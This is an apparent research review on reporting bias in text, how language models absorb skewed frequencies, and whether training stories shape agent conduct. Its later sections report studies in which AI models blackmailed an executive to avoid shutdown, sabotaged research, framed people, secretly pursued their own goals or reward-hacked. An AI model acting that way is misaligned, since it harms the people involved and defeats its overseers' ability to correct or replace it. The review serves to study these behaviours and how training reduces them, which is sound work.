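In *How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (1999), Pamela Oliver and Daniel Myers compared police records of 382 public events in a small American city over one year with local newspaper coverage. The newspapers covered about a third of the events, and favoured large ones and those that involved conflict. Jennifer Earl and colleagues reviewed this line of research in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (2004). They distinguish selection bias (which events newspapers report) from description bias (how accurately they report them). Newspapers tend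 to report basic facts accurately, such as the date and place of a protest, so selection bias is the greater problem for anyone estimating how common or successful protests are.

Newspapers also differ in which protests they cover. The Columbia Journalism Review describes research by King and Sarah Soule that found 342 articles in *The New York Times* about protests against public corporations between 1962 and 1990. *The Wall Street Journal* covered 6% of the protests the *Times* reported, and *The Washington Post* covered less than 10%. Together, the two papers reported only two protests that the *Times* had missed.

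These comparisons show which events get covered, but success skew also depends on how the events turned out. The best available pair of reporting rates comes from lawsuits. Garber and Bower (1999), in *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, collected verdicts from 1983 to 1996 in cases where injured people sued carmakers, then searched dozens of newspapers for articles prompted by each verdict.

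| Verdict | Number | Covered by at least one newspaper | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker won | 259 | 9 | 3.5% |
| Injured person won | 92 | 38 | 41% |
| Injured person won, with punitive damages (included in the row above) | 16 | 10 | 63% |

Newspapers were about 12 times as likely to report an injured person's victory as a defeat. Garber and Bower worried that their search terms had missed some articles about defeats, so they searched local newspapers more intensively for 12 of those defeats and found no additional articles.

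The success formula also needs the true rate at which injured people win. The 351 verdicts can't supply it, because most came from a trade journal whose editor relied on lawyers to send in results, and lawyers for carmakers had more reason to advertise their victories there. Garber and Bower cite a better figure from six Californian counties, where people injured in vehicles won 36.8% of 201 comparable trials. The apparent success rate is then:

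0.368 × 0.413 / (0.368 × 0.413 + 0.632 × 0.035) = 87%

Someone who learned about these trials from newspapers would think that injured people win almost nine times in ten, but they win fewer than four in ten. This result doesn't depend much on the Californian figure. Even a true rate of 21%, which the trade journal alone implies and which Garber and Bower consider too low, gives an apparent rate of about 75%. The formula also counts each covered verdict only once, so it ignores the extra articles that a spectacular award attracts.

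Garber and Bower cite a study by Bailis and MacCoun of 118 magazine articles about injury lawsuits. The articles similarly gave disproportionate space to cases that the injured person won and to large awards.

News coverage clearly makes these lawsuits look more successful than they are. But the factor of 12 can't be assumed to hold for public shaming, because a jury award gives reporters a date, a sum of money and a courtroom to write about, and a landlord quietly returning a deposit gives them very little. The same calculation isn't possible for King's boycotts, because his sample contains only boycotts that newspapers had reported. It would be easiest to repeat for petitions, since a public list of attempts already exists.

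### Publicity as a cause of success

The newspapers that Garber and Bower studied reported on verdicts that juries had already reached, so coverage couldn't have changed the outcome, but it can change the outcome of a boycott. The Kellogg School reports that targeted companies' share prices fell by an average of half a percent after the first announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. BYU reports that in the earlier research with Soule, the amount of space the media gave the story affected the share price, but the number of protesters did not.

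If publicity causes success, the success rate of boycotts covered in newspapers may mislead someone planning one. A quarter of prominent boycotts may win something, but a campaigner can't choose to have a prominent one. King found that boycotts received more coverage when a formal organisation ran them, a celebrity endorsed them or they included public demonstrations. Companies with the highest reputations attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. A tenant with a grievance against a landlord who owns six flats has none of these advantages.

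Causation may also run the other way, with reporters drawn to campaigns that already seem to be winning. King found that continuing coverage led to further falls in the share price and that a fall in the share price had a marginal effect on later coverage, which is consistent with both directions.

Publicity may also have become somewhat less effective since those boycotts. King told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that companies might now do better to "wait it out", because activists on both sides target so many of them that each campaign gets less attention. Wang gives retailers the same advice. A training corpus mixes text from several decades, so it can make a tactic look more effective than it is today, even if every article was accurate when published. The same problem affects mass protest, because accounts of successful protests in the 1990s are still in circulation.

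### Successes that leave no text

Some of the evidence points the other way, towards a record that understates these tactics. Backlash makes news too, as Goya's buycott did.

Targets also have reasons to conceal their concessions, which makes successes harder for researchers to count. A company that admits to yielding invites the next boycott. Much activism consists of monitoring and criticising companies without launching a campaign, and a company that changes a supplier or rewrites a policy in response may never mention the criticism.

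When public shaming succeeds in a private dispute, the evidence can disappear. A landlord who wants to clear his name may return a deposit on condition that the tenant deletes her post about him. If he refuses to return it, she has good reason to leave the post up, and a web crawler can then find an accusation with no sign that it worked.

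## Whether models copy the frequencies of text or correct for them

A model trained on skewed text may assume that the world has the same proportions as the text, or it may correct for the skew. Researchers have studied this much more for colours, everyday events and people's motives than for disputes.

### Murders, hugs and green bananas

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) showed that text is a poor guide to real frequencies. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006. That is roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash and 2.7 per motorcycle crash. The mentions cover many years and countries, so only the huge difference between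 the two ratios is meaningful.

They also found an apparent skew toward success. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, though most races have more losers than winners. Part of the gap is probably due to wording, because a runner who finishes fourth seldom writes that she "lost the race".

One explanation for why text misrepresents how often things happen is that people leave out what a listener can assume and mention what a listener will find interesting. A program that treats what people record as representative can reach badly wrong conclusions. For example, Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it contained from that time were famous.

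Gordon and Van Durme added that text frequencies are the right ones for some tasks, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. Pretraining is another such task. A base model that assigns a higher probability to "murdered" than to "hugged" is predicting text correctly, and the mistake comes only when someone treats those probabilities as a measure of how often people do these things.

Later researchers used colours as a simple test, because people agree on the typical colour of objects such as bananas. In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) asked people how often 521 objects appear in each of 11 colours, then put similar questions to 14 language models. The models' answers matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgements. For objects with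 one typical colour, counting phrases gave the right colour 44% of the time, and the best model was right 43% of the time.

Those models were small, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM named the right colour for 82% and 81% of the single-colour objects. Without examples they scored 71% and 53%, so part of the success depended on showing the models what kind of answer was wanted. As models grew, their answers agreed more with people's, while their agreement with phrase counts levelled off or fell.

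Models have been less accurate about events, which include disputes. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five base models pairs of sentences and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. When one sentence was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", the models chose correctly in 93% to 98% of pairs, and people did so in all of them. When one was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", the models scored between 74% and 84%, against 95% for people. Larger models did better, but even one with 30 billion parameters still scored below people.

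Beliefs about tactics depend on the harder distinction, between likely and unlikely events. A landlord could give in after one angry post, but a tenant needs to know how likely that is. The models were also sensitive to wording. Their scores for two sentences with the same meaning agreed only loosely, while people gave such pairs nearly the same ratings.

### Newer models still follow frequency in places

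Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and found the same gap. They then compared impossible sentences that ended in a related word with possible sentences that ended in an unrelated one. Models tended to assign a higher probability to a car being "given a parking ticket by the brake" than "by the explorer", because the word "brake" is associated with cars. In the hardest of these comparisons, every model scored at or below chance, and smaller models often beat larger ones.

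Something similar could happen with conflict scripts. "Boycott", "outrage" and "apology" often appear together, so a model may be likely to continue a boycott story with the company giving in, even if it has no good estimate of how often companies do. But the model may contain better information than its choice of words suggests. *Is This Just Fantasy?* offers evidence that models' internal representations reflect human judgements of plausibility, and Kauf and colleagues could also read plausibility from their models' internal states.

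Frequency still affects models' answers in other tests. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) had four small open models explain their own internal states. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap in training frequency multiplied the odds of colour bias by 5.7 to 9.3, but frequency predicted which individual answers would show the bias only slightly better than guessing. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models can tell if one statement follows from another. The models did well when word frequency favoured the right answer and worse when it didn't, and further training on such tasks made them depend more on frequency.

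Colours may also be unusually easy to correct. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that combine images with text, points out that a model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to a horse. It can't do the same with time, because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", and only about 0.2% of the captions in its training data help with such reasoning. Quiet settlements may be more like time than colour. Accepting a replacement toaster, letting a neighbour's fence stand and waiting for an insurer to pay have few words in common, so a model might not learn them as examples of one successful approach.

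*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) comes closest to separating the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. It uses 4,442 groups of opinion questions to test Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, at each stage of its training. The model picked the monarch when asked to choose a random popular butterfly, however the question was worded. Most such persistent biases were already present after pretraining, while preferences that vanished on rewording grew at every later stage. Further training to remove the biases reduced the persistent ones by 4.5 percentage points and the wording-dependent ones by 10.3.

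This result supports the inheritance view only on which answer a model tends to give first. If an agent has a usual response to a refusal, later training might not easily change it. The result doesn't show that false beliefs persist in the same way, because choosing a butterfly involves no claim about the world.

### Where a correction could come from

A model learns to continue many kinds of document, which treat the same subject differently. In a magazine feature, the words "residents announced a boycott, and within a week the company" are usually followed by something dramatic. In a summary of King's research, "the share of these boycotts that won a concession was" should be followed by about 25%. A model that predicts both passages well has learned both the skewed frequencies in stories and the measured rate. Which one a user gets may depend on the kind of document the question resembles,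 so the same model can copy the frequencies of text in some settings and correct for them in others.

Statistics and surveys are the most direct source of correction. Remarks that a case is unusual are another, and Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Similarly, "To my amazement, he paid the day after I posted his name" implies that such posts usually fail. But these remarks reveal what the writer expected, which can be wrong. People who overestimate the number of abusive users as badly as those in Lee and colleagues' surveys will express surprise at civility that is normal.

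Small words such as "most" also help. Liu and colleagues asked their models what colour "most" bananas are, and suggest that large models may have learned that writers don't use "most" with unusual colours. The equivalent for disputes is to ask what happens to most tenants who complain, instead of for an account of one tenant's complaint.

A model could also correct for the frequencies in text by reasoning about why people write. In newspaper coverage of the kind of lawsuits Garber and Bower studied, injured people win about 6.9 cases for each one they lose, but newspapers are about 11.8 times as likely to report a win as a loss. Dividing 6.9 by 11.8 gives odds of 0.58 to 1, or a success rate of 37%, which is the true figure. A model that has read both the news stories and the research on news coverage has the information to make this correction, but it is unknown whether any model does so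 without prompting.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. When the scenario stated the rate, every model repeated it exactly. In 60 scenarios without a stated rate, the two answers didn't add up to 100. For 14 models, the average total was 4 to 17 points too high.

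Cho and Koshiyama call those 14 models optimistic, but their formula doesn't support the label:

skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

This is the same as adding the two answers and subtracting 100. A model that overrates failure gets the same positive score as one that overrates success, so the score shows that the estimates are inconsistent but not which way they lean. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen models tested and raised it in all four Llama models. A general claim that post-training makes models more or less hopeful would therefore need much better support.

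Their other results suggest that giving a model a number works better than warning it. When they told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic, its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points. One sentence of favourable background, such as a founder's ten years of experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points in the two models they tested. A tenant who describes her case vividly could raise her agent's estimates in the same way.

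A model cannot correct its estimate of a rate that nobody has measured. The web contains no good figure for how often tenants succeed by naming their landlords, so a model has only the stories and whatever it can infer from them. A published number can also mislead when it is quoted without its context, as King's 25% does if the word "prominent" is left out.

### What models expect of people

Models can predict some social outcomes quite well, which would be hard to explain if they only copied common phrases. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, built a system that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from memorization, because the experiments were already published. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes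 a study by Hewitt and colleagues that included unpublished experiments. GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of many effects in that study too.

Chen, Hu and Lu's system did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Public shaming depends on norms and on views of right and wrong, so models probably know less about it than the system's overall accuracy suggests.

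Models may learn what people believe about each other instead of what people do. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) cites research on risky decisions in which models matched people's expectations of others better than they matched actual choices. People in that research expected others to be more rational than they were. People also overestimate how many others are hostile online, as their guess that 43% of Reddit users are abusive shows. A model that learned these beliefs could therefore overestimate both people's rationality and their hostility.

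Models also exaggerate social patterns that people often write about. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' simulated survey answers with real ones. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60% to 69% of it in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the real variation but explained up to 67% in the models' answers. A model can get the direction of a pattern right but greatly overstate its strength, and it could make the same mistake about which kinds of people start feuds.

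*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related error. Most of the models it tested were more prone than people to attribute infrequent behaviour to the less frequent of two groups. Such a model might attribute too much of the hostility in a text to a small community, even if the text reported each group's conduct in proportion.

### A whistleblower's motives

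The most detailed study of how models read other people's motives found that they see too little hostility, not too much, as all these errors would suggest. In the study, Wu and Shi used a scenario in which a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Dr Bauer then either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper.

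The human answers came from earlier experiments by Brotzeller and colleagues. One group of 125 people read the events as something that had happened on their own team, and another group of 742 read them as something they had heard about later. Both groups used a scale of 1 to 6 to rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's reasons. There were three statements for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague. Wu and Shi gave the same statements to Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, which answered as 200 invented respondents for each version of the story.

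When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did and his self-interest about one point lower. It also rated the wish to harm 0.5 to 1 point lower across the four versions. Four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, and five models from other developers showed much the same pattern.

Gemma did not always rate Dr Bauer's motives more favourably than people did. When he kept quiet, it rated him below the human average on every motive, including the two good ones. Like people, it rated his wish to harm highest when he went to the newspaper. The models therefore seem to treat exposing someone publicly as potentially hostile, but they rate it as less hostile than people do.

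A low rating could mean that the model doesn't represent malice internally, or that it does but doesn't report it in its rating. To separate these, Wu and Shi trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something. They trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that gave the person different motives. They put the probe's reading and the model's stated rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite motive. These are the results when Dr Bauer told the authorities.

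| Motive | Internal reading | Stated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |

For the two bad motives, the differences between the columns are small enough to be chance, so the model apparently wasn't leaving a suspicion out of its answers. For the two good motives, its answers reported much more than the probe found. A developer could try to fix the inflated praise by adjusting the model's answers, but an instruction to be more suspicious wouldn't supply a suspicion that the model never formed. These readings come from one model of modest size, and a probe can miss information stored in another form.

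The gap was wider when people explained the behavior in their own words. In another of Brotzeller's experiments, 201 people read about an insurance employee whose colleagues had misled customers, and wrote down why he acted as he did. Depending on what he did, 8.5% to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma mentioned such a wish in 0% to 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. Adding an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair left it between 0% and 7%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

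An agent in a real dispute usually has a record of the grudge. A tenant's agent, for example, will read months of angry messages before it has to guess why the landlord is refusing to pay. The model's charitable default may therefore matter mainly at the start of a dispute. Once a quarrel is on record, the model might infer malice as readily as people do, or more readily. The free-form answers can't show which, because Wu and Shi had no human answers to the version with the grudge.

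The source of the charity is also unknown, because the comparison with the matching base model was uninformative. The base model's ratings fell in a narrow range, so texts that stated a motive and texts that stated its opposite differed by only about half a point, compared with about two and a half points for the post-trained model. The base model's internal readings of the wish to harm were no higher than the post-trained model's. This weakly suggests that post-training didn't remove the malice, which is a problem for anyone who cites this study in support of the replacement view.

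The results also don't show that the models are wrong. Dr Bauer is fictional and has no true motive, so Wu and Shi could only compare the models' answers with human opinion. Brady and colleagues found that readers see more outrage in messages than the writers say they felt. If people are similarly too cynical about whistleblowers, a model that judges them more favorably could be closer to the truth.

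### Which arguments change minds

A model that chooses how to treat people also needs to judge what will persuade them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* using ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that changed their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to judge every reply separately.

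The models agreed with the original posters only slightly more than chance, scoring between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 scored highest. Models and people both favoured long replies and replies with links. People were also more persuaded by new material and assertive wording, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

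Replies that used only emotional appeals changed people's minds 42% of the time, but the models predicted this in only 24% of cases. Replies that combined emotion with personal experience or authority changed minds 43% of the time, and the models predicted 49%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models underrate emotion and overrate credibility. However, the 42% and 24% figures are based on only about 60 replies, or 1% of the total.

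A model's role had a clearer effect. All eight models became more sceptical when they predicted the poster's reaction as an observer instead of answering as the poster. As the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted unsuccessful replies in 38% of all its judgements and missed successful ones in 8%. As an observer, it wrongly accepted replies in 9% and missed successful ones in 38%. The same model might therefore estimate the chance that a tenant's letter will succeed quite differently when it advises her than when it plays the landlord in a rehearsal.

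Models may behave in a third way in live conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that when people debated models, their emotional appeals and personal stories were the most likely to shift the model's position. A model can apparently be persuaded by an appeal that another model, judging it from outside the conversation, would expect to fail.

Nobody in these studies used threats or exposure, and the posters on ChangeMyView had invited others to persuade them. The results bear on persuasion, one of the alternatives to a pressure campaign. An agent that underrates heartfelt requests might abandon a peaceful approach too early, even if it doesn't overrate hostile ones. The experiment also can't show whether models overestimate how often persuasion works, because the researchers chose the replies so that exactly half had succeeded.

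### A test of beliefs about tactics

No published study appears to have asked models how often apologies, complaints, boycotts or public shamings succeed and then checked the answers against known outcomes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes the closest test, which would give models the details available at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and compare their predictions with the trials' outcomes. It predicts that the models' answers will be too optimistic, because failed trials often go unpublished, but it reports no results.

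A version for disputes could start with outcomes that researchers have already counted. Ames and colleagues' survey provides frequencies, such as how many people with a legal problem go to court, while the Downing Street petitions and Garber and Bower's lawsuits provide success rates. Questions about frequency and success need separate scores, because a model may think that public shaming is common but ineffective, or rare but effective.

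The lawsuits are especially useful because both the true rate and the rate in newspapers are known. That makes it possible to measure how far a model copies its text:

copying score = (model's log odds − true log odds) ÷ (text's log odds − true log odds)

On a log odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds, a change from 1% to 2% is larger than one from 50% to 51%. A model that gives the true rate scores 0, and one that repeats the newspapers' rate scores 1. Here are some possible answers to how often injured people win such trials.

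| Model's answer | Copying score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.3 | Corrects too much |
| 37% | 0 | Gives the true rate |
| 60% | 0.4 | Corrects partly |
| 87% | 1 | Copies the newspapers |
| 95% | 1.4 | Exaggerates the newspapers' skew |

A model might score well on these lawsuits only by recalling Garber and Bower's article. That would still correct for the frequencies in web text, but it wouldn't help with tactics that nobody has studied. The test therefore also needs cases that ended after the model's training cutoff, and petitions would be the easiest to collect.

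Comparing tactics is harder because researchers would have to recruit tenants when their landlords first refuse to return a deposit and follow each of them until the dispute ends. They could then compare tenants who asked again with tenants who named the landlord in public, matching them so that each pair had similar sums at stake, similar evidence and the same number of earlier requests. Matching would account for the fact that tenants who go public tend to have harder cases, but these tenants may still differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as how angry they are.

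For each case, the model would see only what the tenant knew when she chose her next step. Researchers would ask the model for the percent chance that she gets her money back and, in a separate conversation, the percent chance that she doesn't. Averaging the first answer with 100 minus the second would cancel the inconsistency that Cho and Koshiyama found. Researchers should also ask the model to answer both as an outside observer and as the tenant's agent, given how much the role mattered on ChangeMyView.

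Base models need more careful testing because they don't reliably answer questions. Researchers could write the opening of a statistical report and measure which number the model predicts next. To avoid Wu and Shi's difficulty, they should first check that the base model can reproduce rates stated in the text and can tell a very low rate from a very high one. If it passes, they can compare its copying score with that of its post-trained version. If the score fell after post-training, that would mean developers had corrected the skew, while a score below 0 would mean they had replaced it with the opposite error.

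A further condition would test whether a model can correct for a skew it has been told about. Researchers could give it 18 news reports of deposit disputes, tell it that reporters cover successful shamings eight times as often as failed ones, and ask for the true success rate. To answer correctly, the model would have to divide the odds of success in the reports by eight rather than just count the successes. Removing the sentence about the reporters would then show whether the model allows for selective coverage without being told about it.

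## Whether stories in training text change what agents do

A model could learn that public shaming usually works and still never shame anyone. To find out whether text changes behaviour, researchers have to alter a model's training text, keep the rest of its training the same and observe how it behaves. Several groups have now done this, mostly with text about AI rather than human disputes.

### Good and bad AIs in pretraining text

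Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained the first version on unfiltered text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, including hostile robots from science fiction. The removed text made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus millions of documents that other models had written, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

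The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either pass on its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The secretive choice counts as misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers want. The added documents covered the same scenarios as 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 2,800 documents per question in each direction. The researchers held out the other 1,503 questions, so no documents matched them.

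In another experiment, the researchers added the documents only in a final billion tokens of base training, where they made up half of the tokens. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The post-trained models received no special instructions about character.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
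|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good examples at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Good examples had a large effect even on held-out questions. Bad examples spread throughout training had only a small effect on matched questions and none on held-out ones. The ordinary base model had little preference either way. On matched questions, it chose the misaligned answer slightly less often than the 50% expected by chance, and the bad examples raised that to about 50%. Similar bad examples had a much stronger effect at the end of training, when about a tenth as much text raised misaligned choices on held-out questions from 40% to 68%.

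The filtered model provides the only evidence here about text that people wrote. Its lower rate suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. However, the blocklist removed technical and everyday discussion as well as stories. The researchers also trained only one model per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

A reader of Tice and colleagues' work asked whether the good examples helped because of their content or because the model saw them early. After post-training, models that saw good examples only at the end of pretraining did almost as well as models that saw them throughout. This partly answers the question, suggesting that content matters more than early exposure.

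One of the personality tests Tice and colleagues used comes closer to human disputes, with a question about whether to destroy someone's business in revenge. The answers range from discussing the grievance directly to spreading rumours. Good examples lowered the base model's scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), but post-training removed most of the differences between models. On this evidence, stories about AIs in dangerous situations have little lasting effect on how a model treats a rival.

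### When bad examples make a model easier to correct

After post-training, the model that had been trained on bad examples throughout made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for toxic language. When toxic text made up 10% of the pretraining data, the model's scores on two toxicity tests rose from 41 to 50 and from 31 to 46. But its toxicity was also easier to reduce. Adding a prompt lowered the scores to 29 and 25, and weak steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it generates text, lowered them to 16 and 20. Models trained on clean data improved less under both treatments. Training on more toxic text may lead a model to represent toxicity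 more distinctly, making it easier for developers to target.

If conflict works the same way, a model that has read about thousands of feuds might recognise a developing feud well enough to avoid it. Filters that remove hostile pages would then make the model worse at this, which supports the replacement view.

However, the benefit depends on someone correcting the behaviour. Developers already train against insults, but that training may miss public shaming that is polite. Tice and colleagues also found that post-training made the models trained on good examples slightly worse. They attribute this to safety data that mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their test questions concerned deception and power-seeking. Safety data that leaves out disputes could similarly fail to correct an agent's tendency to shame people publicly.

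The timing of bad examples also matters. Bad examples at the end of base training left the post-trained model worse than the ordinary one, at 46%. Quarrels from the open web are spread throughout pretraining, so they resemble the less harmful condition. Text that a developer concentrates in midtraining could have a larger effect.

### The blackmail tests and how Anthropic explained them

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested models in fictional companies where harmful actions would help them reach a goal or avoid replacement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known case. An AI with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

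Blackmail is a form of conflict close to public shaming, because the blackmailer privately threatens to expose someone. The blackmail rates in Anthropic's tests come from a scenario that gives the AI a secret, a motive and little time, so they don't show how often AI would blackmail people in ordinary work. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments when it published the tests, though the model misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. Anthropic has since called the attack on Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, a real-world warning sign.

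Kutasov and colleagues considered two main explanations for the blackmail. Post-training might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have come from pretraining and persisted because post-training did too little to discourage it. When they ran a scaled-down version of post-training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly, then levelled off. If post-training had been rewarding blackmail, misconduct should have risen.

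The researchers' longer account also considers the possibility that training in skills such as coding had affected the model's conduct in unexpected ways. They reject this partly because conduct kept improving during reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about the effects of rewards for coding. The higher rate of misconduct under names other than Claude also supports their explanation.

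### What reduced the misconduct

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. This reduced its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to 3%.

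A set of conversations with much less text worked as well as the best of these. In each one, a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule for a reasonable goal, and Claude gives careful advice. Claude takes no action in any of them, but training on them changed how it acted in the traps. This is encouraging for disputes, because a model might learn to handle its own conflicts better by learning to advise people about theirs.

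Other experiments used documents instead of conversations. The researchers wrote articles about the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and stories about AIs that live up to them. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The set-up differed from the one that produced the 22% and 3% figures, so the results don't show which method works better.

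About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding them reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories are the closest thing in this work to peaceful conflict scripts. Many were about ordinary conversations with users, and none described the blackmail situation, but they still made a hostile response in it less likely.

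Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels that a model had rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories had much less effect than documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest this is because much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because their small models couldn't apply a lesson from a river journey to a high-stakes decision.

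### A working cure and an unproven cause

The experiments show that adding text about good AIs can reduce blackmail, and that the improvement can survive further training. They don't show which text led Claude to blackmail. Anthropic said on social media that it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

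Hyperstition is the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps to bring it about. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects that the research is only loosely connected to this claim, noting that much of it concerns training a model to reason about ethics. Futurism's *Blame Game* accuses Anthropic of shifting responsibility to the internet, but this criticizes the company's motives and does not address the evidence.

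The objection is partly right. Advice conversations may work by teaching the model a skill it lacked, regardless of why it misbehaved before. The positive stories are better evidence because they changed behaviour by changing what the model had read about AIs. But they could have overridden a tendency that came from something other than stories. A developer would need to remove stories about evil AIs from pretraining, repeat the old post-training and rerun the blackmail test to test the claim directly. Tice and colleagues came closest by training a model on filtered data, but the model was small and they tested it with multiple-choice questions.

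At least two other explanations fit the results. Claude may have drawn on stories about people, since novels and news reports contain many employees who learn a damaging secret just before they lose their jobs. Or it may have worked out a plan without following any story. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, the model reasons that it can't serve its goal once it is shut down, and that using the affair would be the most effective way to prevent the shutdown. Schank's planner would arrive at the same threat by checking what the other party fears. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acted, so this example can't establish which explanation is right.

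AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's values compared with post-training. Claude, for instance, shows more interest in animal rights than most people who write online or most fictional robots. This is a good argument against expecting a finished assistant to resemble the average of its training text. The argument is weaker for situations that post-training didn't cover, and Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail test was one of them.

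### How easily later training overrides earlier reading

In an experiment discussed in the same article, a model trained on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) became more likely to do it. AI Futures Project notes that even simple post-training removed most of this tendency, if it targeted behaviour and not just the format of answers.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a more lasting influence. They trained models on documents about how an assistant should behave, then trained them all on the same examples. Models given different documents ended up with different values. Such documents can therefore affect what a model learns from later examples, especially if the examples fit more than one motive.

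In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. One version of the model was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, this version followed the charter 90% of the time.

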